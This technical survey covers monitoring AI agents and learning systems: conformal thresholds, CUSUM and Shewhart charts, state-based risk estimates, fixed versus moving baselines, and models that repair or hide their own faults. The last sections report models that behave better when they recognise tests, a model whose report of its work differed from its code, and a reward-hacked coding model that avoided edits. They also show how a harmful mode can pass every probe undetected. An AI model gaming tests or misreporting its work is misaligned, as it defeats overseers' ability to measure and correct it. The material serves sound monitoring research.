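To limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs, with at most a 5% chance of exceeding that limit, the operator needs 59 successful runs and uses the highest score among them as the threshold. If more than 5% of successful runs scored above that level, there would be less than a 5% chance that none of the 59 did. Lowering the limit to 1% of successful runs, with the same 5% chance of exceeding it, takes 299 runs. The scores within a run can depend on each other in any way, which is a large advantage over control charts. However, new runs must resemble the old ones.

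The score can come from a verifier, a second model that rates each step. Sadhuka and colleagues convert the ratings so far into a likelihood ratio between failing and successful runs. On six datasets, this caught more failures than a threshold on the raw ratings. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found that the raw threshold was competitive on maths problems and harmful conversations, and that its alarms came earlier. However, the paper averaged the delay only over the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late in a run looks slower.

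The choice of score made a larger difference. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, a verifier trained to grade mathematical reasoning caught over 90% of one model's wrong solutions, while the model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, caught about half.

### Predicting the next step

Running a verifier at every step can cost more than the agent. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that takes less than a millisecond per step and is trained only on healthy runs. It turns each step into 43 to 60 numbers in three channels: the text of the step, the model's uncertainty about its words, and facts about the action, such as the tool used and any error. An echo-state network, which is a neural network with fixed random connections where only the output layer is trained, then predicts the next step's numbers.

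The prediction error corresponds to the innovation in a Kalman filter. A channel's surprise is its largest squared error at that step, relative to its usual size and averaged over several networks. Each of the three channels has its own CUSUM of standardised surprise, and the monitor raises an alarm when any total exceeds a threshold based on the highest totals in healthy runs. Keeping the totals separate prevents a disturbance in the four uncertainty numbers from being hidden by averaging them with all the others. This arrangement mattered more than the choice of network. A different recurrent network did better than the echo-state network when Dubey gave it the same CUSUMs.

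The trials covered 2,823 runs by three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. (Dubey says in one place that 770 of the runs used real tools and in another that all of them did.) In most of the failing runs, software had injected a fault at a known step. Detection varied widely across nine sets of runs, and some sets did not contain every fault.

| Injected fault | Share of faulty runs detected |
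|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself | 48–100% |
| Series of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| Search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The last two faults corrupt what the agent reads without necessarily changing how it behaves. Dubey therefore added nine measures of content, such as how closely a search result matches the query. In 313 runs with corrupted content, the detection rate rose from 27% to 58%. A wrong number in the right format still goes undetected, because nothing else in the record conflicts with it.

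Accumulating surprise helps only if enough of the run remains. Dubey compared the monitor with a memoryless one that measures how unusual each step is by itself, much as a Shewhart chart does. Over 1,002 runs with injected faults, the advantage in detection grew with the number of steps left after the fault:

| Steps left after the fault | Advantage of the accumulating monitor |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 points |
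| 4 to 8 | 14 points |
| 9 or more | 40 points |

Real failures may leave little time to raise an alarm. Dubey also tried the monitor on AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another team. Of its 771 failures, 61% ended within three steps of the decisive error, and only 7% had nine or more steps left. The monitor's AUROC was 0.745. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failing run a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, the monitor caught 4.8% of failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random. A monitor with a respectable AUROC can therefore be useless when an operator can tolerate only a few false alarms.

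The monitor also depends heavily on the model it learned from. Dubey calibrated it on one open model, Qwen 2.5, and used it on another, Llama 3.1, with the same tasks, tools and faults. AUROC was 0.53, and 75% of healthy runs raised an alarm. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, AUROC rose to 0.89. If a provider replaces a model without notice, the step-by-step monitor may therefore fail that same day. When alarms suddenly become common across all kinds of runs, the operator should check the daily probes for a change of model before investigating individual runs.

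### Checks that need no baseline

Agents often fail in less obvious ways than the injected faults that are convenient for testing. Dubey collected 30 runs without injected faults, using a high temperature to make the models less predictable. Eleven runs failed. In seven the agent stopped without an answer, in three it made up a count, and in one it mixed in material that its sources didn't support. The monitor caught one of the three made-up counts, and overall it ranked failed runs above successful ones no better than chance. A five-line program that checks for an empty final step or an unfinished tool call caught all seven runs that stopped without an answer, with no false alarms.

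Dubey then wrote checks for tasks in which the agent must add up figures. One recomputes the total from the tool results the agent received. Another confirms that the agent made every required tool call. The table compares these checks with the statistical monitor on the same runs.

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms in 63 healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed total | 60% | 0 |
| Recomputed total and required calls | 96% | 0 |
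| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 (17%) |

The comparison is biased in favour of the checks, because Dubey wrote them after inspecting failures in these runs. In 120 later runs with the checks unchanged, the recomputed total caught 54% of failures and both checks together caught 93%, again with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, but that is well below the monitor's 17%.

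Such checks work only where the task has a verifiable answer and a known list of required calls. Negotiating a contract, for example, has neither. The check that recomputes the total also can't run until the agent states its own total, at the end of the run. Another check works during the run by comparing each tool result with the forms the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and 46% of runs with corrupted context, nearly always within one step of the fault.

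A late alarm can still be useful if the answer hasn't reached the user. Dubey returned each failed run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there. Retrying without feedback fixed 16% of the failures. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving it the right answer, fixed 45% and raised the success rate over all 120 runs from 52% to 73%.

Some failures have no change point. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to find the action after which the agent could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 runs had such an action. In the others, the agent gave up or handed the customer to a person while success was still possible. A change-point detector has little to detect in such a run, but a check for unfinished work may catch the failure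 immediately.

Naagarajan and Streif also scored completed runs on a similar set of tasks. A measure based on the model's internal activations had an AUROC of 0.787, but the step count alone reached 0.716, because failing runs tended to be longer. Run length can also make a live monitor look better than it is. A monitor that raised an alarm at random on 1% of steps would flag 18% of 20-step runs and 33% of 40-step runs. If the longer runs fail more often, this monitor will seem to detect failure, so any test of a live monitor should compare it with the step count.

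### Estimating the chance of an unsafe state

Suppose a household robot puts a pot on the stove and then goes to the front door for a parcel. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the risk of fire grows while it is away. *PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2025) presents a monitor that estimates the chance of reaching an unsafe state from the current one.

An expert writes a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than the limit. The answers define an abstract state. ProbGuard then counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state in past runs. It adds one to the count of every possible move, so that a move missing from a small sample doesn't get a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain like the one inside an HMM, except that the monitor reads the state directly and doesn't need to estimate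 it by filtering.

If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, the chance $u_i$ of ever reaching the unsafe state satisfies

$$u_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,u_j,$$

with $u = 1$ for the unsafe state and $u = 0$ for a safe ending. For example, suppose an agent in the kitchen with the stove on has a 50% chance of staying there at each step, a 30% chance of switching the stove off and a 20% chance of leaving. Once away, it has a 50% chance of returning, a 30% chance of staying away within the limit and a 20% chance of exceeding it. Counting a switched-off stove as a safe ending, the two equations give a 16% risk in the kitchen and a 40% risk away from it.

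ProbGuard intervenes when the chance of remaining safe falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 70%, it would intervene in this example when the agent leaves the kitchen. With a threshold of 90%, it would intervene as soon as the stove is on, which would prevent most cooking.

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on a simulated household agent running on GPT-4o-mini, with 30 past runs for each task. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

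| Response | Required chance of remaining safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Any monitor that stops enough runs will prevent harm, so a fair baseline is stopping runs at random before they start. Random stopping would reduce unsafe runs and completed tasks in the same proportion. At the same 10.4% task completion rate, it would leave 7.1% of runs unsafe, compared with 2.6% for ProbGuard. ProbGuard therefore does distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones, though at its strictest setting it also stops most of the useful work. Warnings gave a much better balance between safety and task completion.

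The second test used Apollo, a self-driving system built from neural networks and hand-written rules, without a language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 70%, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At 50%, the false-alarm rate was 75%. At 30%, there were no false alarms and the earliest warning came 15.84 seconds ahead, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead, too late for a person to take over.

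The risk estimates can be wrong if the abstract states leave out relevant information. In the stove example, an agent that has been away for one minute is in the same state as one that has been away for nine, so both get the same risk even if the limit is ten minutes. For traffic rules with deadlines, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state, which solves this problem but requires many more states. Wang and Wei also calculate that guaranteeing household risk estimates within ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs per model, so thirty runs are too few for this guarantee. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would assume that the states capture everything relevant about the past.

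Much of ProbGuard's value seems to come from the expert's conditions. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to programming and customer-service agents. Nobody had written conditions for those tasks, so the paper used the agent's latest action as the state. Even with the best of 20 settings for each dataset, the average AUROC was only 0.64. A classifier trained on labelled failures, using statistics such as how often the agent visited each state, reached 0.82.

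Cho and colleagues also built a live monitor to detect agents stuck in loops. On a set of programming runs, it raised alarms about a third of the way through and had an F1 score of 0.904. However, 84% of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.914.

Their failure classifiers transferred between models better than Dubey's monitor did. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.79 when trained on one language model's runs and applied to another's, compared with 0.88 on the original model. This may be because the tasks and tools largely determine the order of an agent's actions, whichever model it uses. A single map of states built from four models' customer-service runs fitted each model perfectly.

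An operator with many labelled outcomes can also train a network to predict failure directly. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports that such a network outperformed a language-model judge across 24 combinations of task and warning time. Requiring earlier warnings reduced the share of failures caught, and the tests did not cover unfamiliar tasks or agents.

### Seconds or steps

A monitor that accumulates evidence must also discount it, and its designer has to choose whether to do so by the step or by the second. CUSUM subtracts its allowance at every observation, however long the gap between observations. Other monitors give past evidence a weight that halves after a fixed number of seconds. The choice makes no difference with one score a day, but it matters for an agent that may take a second to read a file and then wait ten minutes for a person's approval.

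Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, found this problem by accident. The monitor was a model of human emotions in which an agent's errors and repeated attempts raised a "frustration" level between 0 and 1, and an alarm went off at 0.7 or above. In all five recorded programming runs, the level passed 0.7 between the 12th and 21st actions and stayed there to the end. Modgil first attributed this to frustration building up faster than it decayed. An audit then showed that the software had recorded no time passing between actions, so the decay had never run. In a second correction, Modgil added that none of the monitor's rules could lower frustration when an agent recovered. The alarm counts are still correct, but they can't be used to tell whether the agents recovered.

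*Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) studied the mistake experimentally by replaying 20 recorded runs with a fixed time between actions. The frustration level had a half-life of 150 seconds.

| Time between actions | Runs that reached the threshold | Median number of actions in alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 5 seconds | 19 of 20 | 16 |
| 15 seconds | 14 of 20 | 4 |
| 30 seconds | 5 of 20 | 0 |
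| 60 seconds | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| 150 seconds or more | 0 of 20 | 0 |

The agents' actions were identical in every row. Modgil obtained the same pattern with a much simpler monitor that has no model of emotions:

$$s_t = \min\bigl(1,\; 2^{-\Delta/150}\, s_{t-1} + 0.15\, e_t\bigr).$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the action produced an error and 0 otherwise, and $\Delta$ is the time between actions in seconds. With one second between actions, the level decays by only 13% over 30 actions, so the effects of errors add up. If the level reaches 1, it takes 77 seconds without an error to fall below 0.7, longer than any of the runs would have lasted. With 60 seconds between actions, the level decays by 24% each time. It would settle at 0.62 even if every action produced an error, and would never trigger an alarm.

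A per-step CUSUM on the same errors gave the same alarms at every interval, so speed doesn't affect it, but it isn't necessarily a good detector. It was in alarm for 26 actions in a typical run, and the runs were 25 to 59 actions long. Its allowance was 0.1 errors per action, while the agents' error rates ranged from 9% to 64%, so the total kept rising in nearly every run. A CUSUM for agents needs an allowance above the error rate of ordinary successful runs.

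Modgil also tried an alarm that sounds only when frustration first crosses 0.7 and resets once it falls below 0.5. The alarm sounded at most three times per run, which solves the problem of constant alarms. It was still silent at 150 seconds or more because frustration never reached 0.7.

There is little evidence on how fast agents work. Modgil timed 65 intervals in five runs of a small, fast model and found a median of 1.53 seconds, well within the range where alarms are constant. The first version of the study extended this finding to autonomous programming in general. The corrected version limits it to the setup Modgil measured, because a later comparison found that a production agent with larger models worked more slowly and that the level never reached its maximum in that agent's shorter sessions. The corrected version also no longer treats a correlation between the two monitors as significant,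 since it arose only because both depended on the error rate. All 20 replayed runs came from one programming system.

Counting steps makes sense for evidence that arrives in steps, such as errors. But the danger from a stove left on depends on how long it has been on, and a per-step monitor would miss an agent that spends half an hour on a single action.

Even with a suitable clock, it is hard to test whether an alarm came at the right moment. Modgil asked three people to mark where someone should have intervened in one run of 56 actions. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was marked by all three. Their agreement was barely above chance, so a monitor that matches one person's choices could easily fail to match another's.

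## Monitoring a system that keeps learning

A system that learns in use will move away from its baseline even when it is working well. Suppose the 200 daily probes test a shop's assistant that stores new information from staff. Every five days the shop changes a rule that one of the probes asks about. The assistant learns the new rule, but the answer key still has the old one, so the correct answer counts as a failure. The pass rate falls by half a percentage point every five days, or 0.1 points a day, although customers get answers as good as before. An assistant that was slowly getting worse could produce the same scores.

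A fixed baseline raises an alarm in both cases. A baseline re-estimated from recent scores may raise an alarm in neither.

### A fall of 0.1 points a day

If the true pass rate starts at 90% and falls by 0.1 percentage points a day, it reaches 84% after 60 days. The table shows how far the day's score is, on average, below each of four possible references, in percentage points.

| Reference | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 90 |
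|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of 90% | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Average of the previous 30 days | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Average of the previous 7 days | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Kalman filter's prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Because the Kalman filter follows the decline closely, its innovations stay only about 0.2 standard deviations below zero. A CUSUM of the innovations with the usual allowance of 0.5 would subtract more each day than the decline added. The filter's estimate is still useful, because an operator with a minimum acceptable rate of 85% would see the estimate fall below that level around day 54.

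A CUSUM against the fixed baseline is faster. If noise is ignored, its total starts to rise on day 11, when the shortfall first exceeds the allowance, and crosses a threshold of 5 on day 25. Noise tends to bring the alarm forward, because the total can't go below zero. Knoth, in *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, lists published delays for a slightly higher threshold, 5.62, which gives a false-alarm interval of about 1,730 observations. Converted to the daily probes, they are:

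| Fall per day (points) | Average days to alarm | Points lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.02 | 61.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 98.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.002 | 275 | 0.6 |

With a fixed baseline, a slower decline takes longer to detect, but the system has lost less by the time of the alarm. A moving baseline does not limit the total loss in this way. However, a fixed baseline triggers the alarm just as early for the shop's assistant, which has done nothing wrong.

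The length of a moving window also affects what CUSUM can detect. With a 30-day window, the gap of 1.6 points is 0.74 standard deviations, which exceeds the CUSUM allowance, so the total would eventually cross the threshold. With a 7-day window, the gap is only 0.19 standard deviations, and any alarm would be mostly due to chance. But a longer window also causes more alarms on legitimate learning.

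### Five agents that learn from one another

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared fixed and moving baselines on five simulated agents, each a language model with a memory of questions and answers. Ten of the 50 questions had answers that changed over time. Each agent started with a fifth of the answers and could get the rest only by asking the other agents. Agents that never replaced a stored answer fell to about 20% accuracy on the ten questions with changing answers, so the system had to keep learning to stay useful.

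At each step, the team reduced all the agents' answers to a single number for how much the system's behaviour differed from its behaviour at other times. A Shewhart chart with a fixed baseline from steps 100 to 300 raised repeated alarms as the agents learned. When the baseline covered the previous 200 steps, the number stayed mostly within the chart's limits.

The team then made one agent replace a growing share of its answers with a meaningless phrase, which the other agents could store and repeat. They ran 100 simulations with a fast change, 100 with a slow change that reached the same final share, and 100 with no change, all with the moving baseline. The fast change produced a clear burst of alarms with limits of two, three or five standard deviations. The slow change produced fewer alarms at every setting, and at five standard deviations it was almost indistinguishable from no change.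 Limits that wide make the chart less sensitive, since independent Gaussian scores would cross them only about once in a million steps.

In a run with a slow change, the other agents' accuracy gradually declined and stayed down. In a larger simulation, 100 faulty agents among 100,000 spread the phrase to the memories of 57% of the others, and the chart raised no more alarms than in matching runs without them. But with fewer questions in circulation, a single faulty agent made alarms 1.4 to 1.8 times as frequent in systems of 1,000 or more agents.

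Two simplifications limit what these simulations show about a live monitor. The repeated simulations used a simple retrieval rule in place of the language model, although a comparison with real language-model runs gave similar patterns. The number on the chart was also calculated from the whole record, including later steps that a live monitor would not have yet.

### When the change fills the window

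The weakness of the moving baseline follows from the formula for the chart, which compares today's score $y_t$ with the mean $\bar y$ and standard deviation $s$ of the last $w$ scores:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - \bar y}{s}.$$

If every score in the calculation falls by the same amount, $z_t$ doesn't change. Once a lasting shift is $w$ days old, every score in the window comes from after it, so the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate, whatever the size of the shift.

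Suppose the pass rate falls overnight from 90% to 84% and the baseline covers 30 days. On the first day, the average score is 6 points below the baseline, or 2.9 standard deviations. After 15 days, it is 3 points below. The window contains both old and new scores at that point, which raises $s$ from 2.1 to about 3.7 points, so the gap is 0.8 standard deviations, and after 30 days there is no gap.

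Helm and colleagues prove this result for independent scores whose distribution shifts without changing shape. They acknowledge that the scores in their own simulation were not independent, but say the result extends to scores whose dependence fades with time. Pass counts also become noisier as the pass rate falls, but the chart re-estimates the noise, so the shift still almost disappears.

Switching to CUSUM doesn't solve the problem if its baseline moves. Its running total keeps only the evidence gathered while the shift was entering the window. For the overnight fall of 6 points, that is enough to raise an alarm on about the third day, but a gradual change may never build up enough. A second theorem shows that, under gradual change, harm can build up to a certain limit while the alarm rate stays very close to normal. The theorem requires further assumptions about how faulty agents influence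 the others. Helm and colleagues state these assumptions but do not derive them from the agents' behaviour.

They also conjecture, without proof, that no monitor can both ignore legitimate learning and detect harmful drift caused by every possible adversary. This is plausible for a monitor that measures only how much behaviour has changed, because the same amount of change can be good or bad. A monitor that measures correctness has more information. In the experiment, agents that kept learning stayed nearly perfect on the 40 questions with constant answers, so a monitor that compared accuracy on those questions with a fixed baseline would have raised few alarms about learning and would probably have caught the slow change. Detecting harm confined to the ten questions with changing answers would still require an up-to-date answer key.

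### Repairs that erase the evidence

A monitor with a fixed baseline can also miss a change if the system learns to correct its errors before the monitor has recorded enough of them. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Blind Spot Paradox* using an adaptive random forest, a classifier in which ten decision trees vote. Each tree adjusts its predictions after every labelled example and has an internal change detector. When a tree's detector raises an alarm, the forest replaces that tree with a new one.

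An outside CUSUM added up the forest's errors above the normal rate. The team then abruptly changed the rule linking inputs to labels, which raised the error rate by a known amount. If the error rate jumps by $\Delta$ and the forest takes about $W$ predictions to recover, the total peaks at roughly

$$(\Delta - 0.01)\,W,$$

where 0.01 is the allowance. A larger jump adds evidence faster, but it also makes the forest recover sooner. The peak averaged 5 for a jump of 3 percentage points and about 33 for jumps of 19 to 25 points, but only 19 for a jump of 50 points. By this formula, recovery took the equivalent of about 140 predictions at the full error rate after a 25-point jump and only about 40 after a 50-point jump.

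With an alarm threshold of 25, the CUSUM detected no jumps below 11 points and 92% of jumps of about 33 points, but only 4% of jumps of 50 points.

To find out which kind of learning was responsible, the team replayed 33-point jumps with a threshold of 50 and parts of the forest's learning switched off.

| What the forest could do after the change | Changes detected, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Adjust trees and replace any of them | 0 |
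| Adjust trees and make one replacement | 18 |
| Adjust trees only | 49 |

Across the experiments, adjusting the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in excess errors, and the first replacement for only 0.71%. Yet allowing that first replacement lowered the detection rate by 31 percentage points. Such a small reduction could have this effect because the excess-error total was already close to the threshold, and without replacements it crossed the threshold in only about half the runs.

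Some detectors that compare two windows of data avoid this problem. ADWIN, for example, compares the average error in a recent window with the average in an earlier one, so it doesn't need a fixed total of extra errors. Doubling the jump halves the time CUSUM needs, but cuts the number of predictions ADWIN needs to about a quarter. By the team's fitted curve, doubling the jump also cuts the time before the forest first replaces a tree by a factor of about 3.4, which ADWIN can keep up with but CUSUM can't.

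On simulated financial data with 1,080 changes, ADWIN detected 1,063 when it monitored the adaptive forest. The Page-Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, detected none on the forest but 932 on a single tree without the internal detector. ADWIN also has to run often enough. A common software library runs the ADWIN test only once every 32 predictions by default, and at that setting it missed more than half of the jumps above 35 points.

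Windowed detectors had an advantage on the financial data because the classifier made no errors before each change. On simulated streams with some ordinary errors, another windowed detector, KSWIN, raised eight or nine false alarms per 1,000 predictions and detected 71% of changes, while CUSUM detected 93%. Adaptation can also cause false alarms, because a new tree makes extra errors until it has learned. On one real dataset with a single known change, the Page-Hinkley test raised 86 alarms on the adaptive forest and seven on a non-adaptive tree.

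A forest without the internal detectors left the large changes visible, but after the largest jump its accuracy was about 24 points below the adaptive forest's. Lowering the alarm threshold is a compromise with a smaller drawback. In simulation, Minato and colleagues found that a threshold of about 22 worked for jumps of 20 to 40 points, but no single threshold was reliable across a wider range.

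These experiments covered abrupt changes in tree-based classifiers that received the correct label before making the next prediction. Neural networks learn differently, and language-model agents seldom get labels so quickly, so the size of the effect in those systems is unknown.

### Does a repaired change matter?

The forest made perhaps 20 to 35 extra errors before it recovered from a large change. An alarm about that many poor film recommendations would waste someone's time, but a bank that failed to stop that many frauds has lost money and may face a new method of fraud that it should investigate. An operator who needs to know about changes in the world can't rely on the classifier's accuracy after it has adapted.

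A log of the system's own repairs would help. The forest's software counts tree replacements, so an operator can monitor that count directly. But the forest also replaced a tree about once every 170 predictions when nothing had changed, so the operator needs a baseline for the count.

A system may also improve the measure it is trained on while something else gets worse. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a programming model that Cursor retrains on users' responses, with a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the training reward depended on the quality of the model's edits. The model received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until the company caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

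Each new version had to pass a set of tests before release, but the tests evidently did not prevent this decline. At that pace, a 30-day moving baseline could cover as many as 144 versions. A fixed baseline for the editing rate would have shown the change, though someone would still have had to decide whether the extra questions were helpful.

### Keeping a frozen reference

The most useful precaution is to keep a frozen copy of the original system, including its memory, and send it the same probes as the live system. In the shop example, the frozen copy still passes the 12 probes that go out of date over 60 days, while the live assistant fails them. A person can read those 12 answers in a few minutes and see that the live assistant is right. If the live assistant had got worse, that person would find wrong answers. When the operator can't keep the old model running, its stored answers can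 replace it for fixed probes.

With labelled data, a monitor can compare the changing system with its original error rate. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, raise an alarm when there is strong evidence that

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k(p_k) > R_0(p_0) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $R_k(p_k)$ is the error rate on day $k$ of the version in use that day, $R_0(p_0)$ is the original version's error rate on the original data, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated increase. Improvements raise no alarm, and the limit on false alarms holds however often the operator checks. But the average covers the whole period since monitoring began, so it responds slowly. If the pass rate falls by 0.1 points a day and the tolerance is 5 points, the average crosses the alarm threshold only on day 100, when the current pass rate has already fallen 10 points to 80%.

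The labels must also reflect the system's accuracy, and they may not if doctors have acted on its warnings. Schirmer and colleagues offer a variant that doesn't need labels for new data. They use the model's uncertainty as a sign of error, and recalibrate this measure on a stored labelled dataset for each new version of the model. The variant could still miss errors that the model makes confidently on kinds of input missing from the stored data.

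Another approach is to specify in advance which changes are harmless. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis. If somewhat more young adults arrive, and the training data included many of them, the monitor adjusts its baseline to the new mix. If the patients are much older than those in the training data, or a new strain makes children unusually ill, the monitor raises an alarm. This method separates a change in who the patients are from a change in how illness relates to their characteristics. It helps less with an agent that is supposed to learn new answers to the same questions.

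The choice of reference also matters when an operator approves a series of updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a manufacturer whose updates alternately lowered sensitivity and specificity by 2.5 points, each time raising the other measure by 1.25 points. Each update was acceptable compared with the one before, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A rule that compared each update only with the latest approved version allowed this decline to continue.

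Comparing updates only with the original version caused a different problem. When the proposed versions alternated between better and worse, the rule approved nearly all of them, and performance swung widely. Requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version controlled both problems. This rule is cautious, and in the second simulation, comparing each update with the latest version gave better average performance. The guarantees also assume that the patient population stays much the same.

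### Logging authorised updates

A fixed baseline has to change eventually, or the shop's assistant will keep triggering alarms. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019) advises hospital managers to recalculate a chart's limits only if the change is statistically significant, a known change in the process explains it, and it has lasted. It uses a dice example to show the danger of acting too soon. A character called Shifty recalculates the limits from just four results after a change, and the chart then gives three false signals although the dice have stayed the same.

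The second condition requires a log, which for an AI system should record every new model, prompt, tool and document, and who approved each one. The operator can then mark the date of each change on the chart and set a new baseline after checking the answers. The old baseline should stay on the chart, so that a series of small approved changes can't hide a large total decline.

The law may require some of this record. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that to implement the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, providers must document whether a system keeps learning after release and whether this changes its behaviour.

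Nobody approves each memory an agent stores, so the operator should also save regular copies of the memory and test them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that accumulated memories could weaken an agent's safety behaviour. In a customer-service test, the decline could be abrupt and follow specific incidents, so a monitor designed only for slow drift would be poorly suited to detecting it.

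### Running fast and slow checks together

*MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at the US retailer Target. Every four hours, a language model rates a sample of product recommendations from 1 to 10. A fast check compares the latest average rating with the seven-day average and warns if it is at least 1.5 points lower. A slow check compares the seven-day average with a 30-day average and warns at a gap of 1 point. The design also relies on periodically re-scoring a fixed set of examples to detect changes in how the language model rates. Nesen and colleagues chose the thresholds by judgement and have not yet measured the detection delay or the false-alarm rate.

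Both baselines in the slow check move. If the pass rate in the running example fell by 0.1 points a day, the seven-day average would settle 1.15 points below the 30-day average. With 200 probes a day, that gap is only about 1.7 standard errors. If a third check compared the 30-day average with the fixed 90% baseline, the gap would be about 4.5 points by day 60, or 12 standard errors.

Helm and colleagues suggest running a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together, because one may catch a change that the other misses. For a system that keeps learning, at least one of the charts should have a fixed baseline. Alarms from that chart can go to someone who reads the changed answers, while the fast check handles sudden faults that may need an immediate rollback.

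## When the system or an attacker works against the monitor

A learning system can hide a fault by accident, for example by repairing itself before its errors add up enough to trigger an alarm. Some faults stay hidden because the observations depend on the monitor. For example, a model may learn during training to behave better in tests than in ordinary use, and an attacker who can alter an operator's logs can make them look normal.

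### Models that recognise tests

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line hardly changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

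This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if ordinary use resembles the runs without the extra line, a monitor with recognisable probes would estimate the cheating rate at about a fifth of its true value. An operator can repeat the comparison by sending the daily probes with and without such a line. A large gap shows that the behaviour depends on being tested. A small gap is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the probes even without the line.

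The same tests showed the risk of relying on a model's account of its own work. Fable 5.2's descriptions of some of its solutions looked sound, so peralice at first thought the grader had wrongly marked those solutions as cheating. A closer look showed that the code used different numbers from the ones the model had reported.

Anthropic uses a model's internal activations to measure test awareness. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading these activations reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models.

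In an article, cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes behaviour. Without that estimate, an audit can leave the true misconduct rate very uncertain. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds misconduct in 20, and test awareness shaped a choice in 430 of the others. If awareness made no difference to misconduct, the rate without it would still be 2%. If the 430 would otherwise have shown misconduct as often as the remaining 570, the rate would be 3.5%. If all 430 would have shown misconduct, it would be 45%. The last figure is far-fetched, but the audit alone can't rule it out. Awareness could also increase misconduct, if a model treats a scenario as fiction and does things it would not do to a real user.

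Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Two modes with the same scores

Suppose a system has a healthy mode and a harmful one, but recognises all 200 probes and passes 90% of them in both. The emission probabilities $b_1(y)$ and $b_2(y)$ are then equal for every score $y$. If $\tilde p$ is the predicted probability of the harmful mode before today's score, the HMM's update is

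$$p = \frac{\tilde p\, b_2(y)}{\tilde p\, b_2(y) + (1-\tilde p)\, b_1(y)} = \tilde p.$$

The score cancels out, and so does a whole record of scores, because every possible sequence of modes gives the observed scores the same probability. Smoothing, the Viterbi algorithm and ten years of data therefore add nothing to what the operator assumed at the start.

The filter's output can still look informative. If the operator assumes a 1% chance each night of entering the harmful mode and no chance of leaving it, the filter gives a 26% probability of harm after 30 days and 63% after 100, whatever the scores are.

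If the system recognises only some of the probes, the monitor can still detect a decline, but more slowly. Suppose the pass rate in ordinary use falls from 90% to 84%, but the system recognises 80% of the probes and still passes 90% of those. The daily score then falls by 1.2 points instead of 6. The information in each score is roughly proportional to the square of the fall, so it drops to a twenty-fifth. For a CUSUM with a false-alarm interval of 465 days, the detection delay grows from two or three days to about three weeks.

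An operator could compensate with 25 times as many probes of the same kind. If the system recognises every probe, this doesn't work, and the operator needs another kind of observation whose distribution differs between the two modes.

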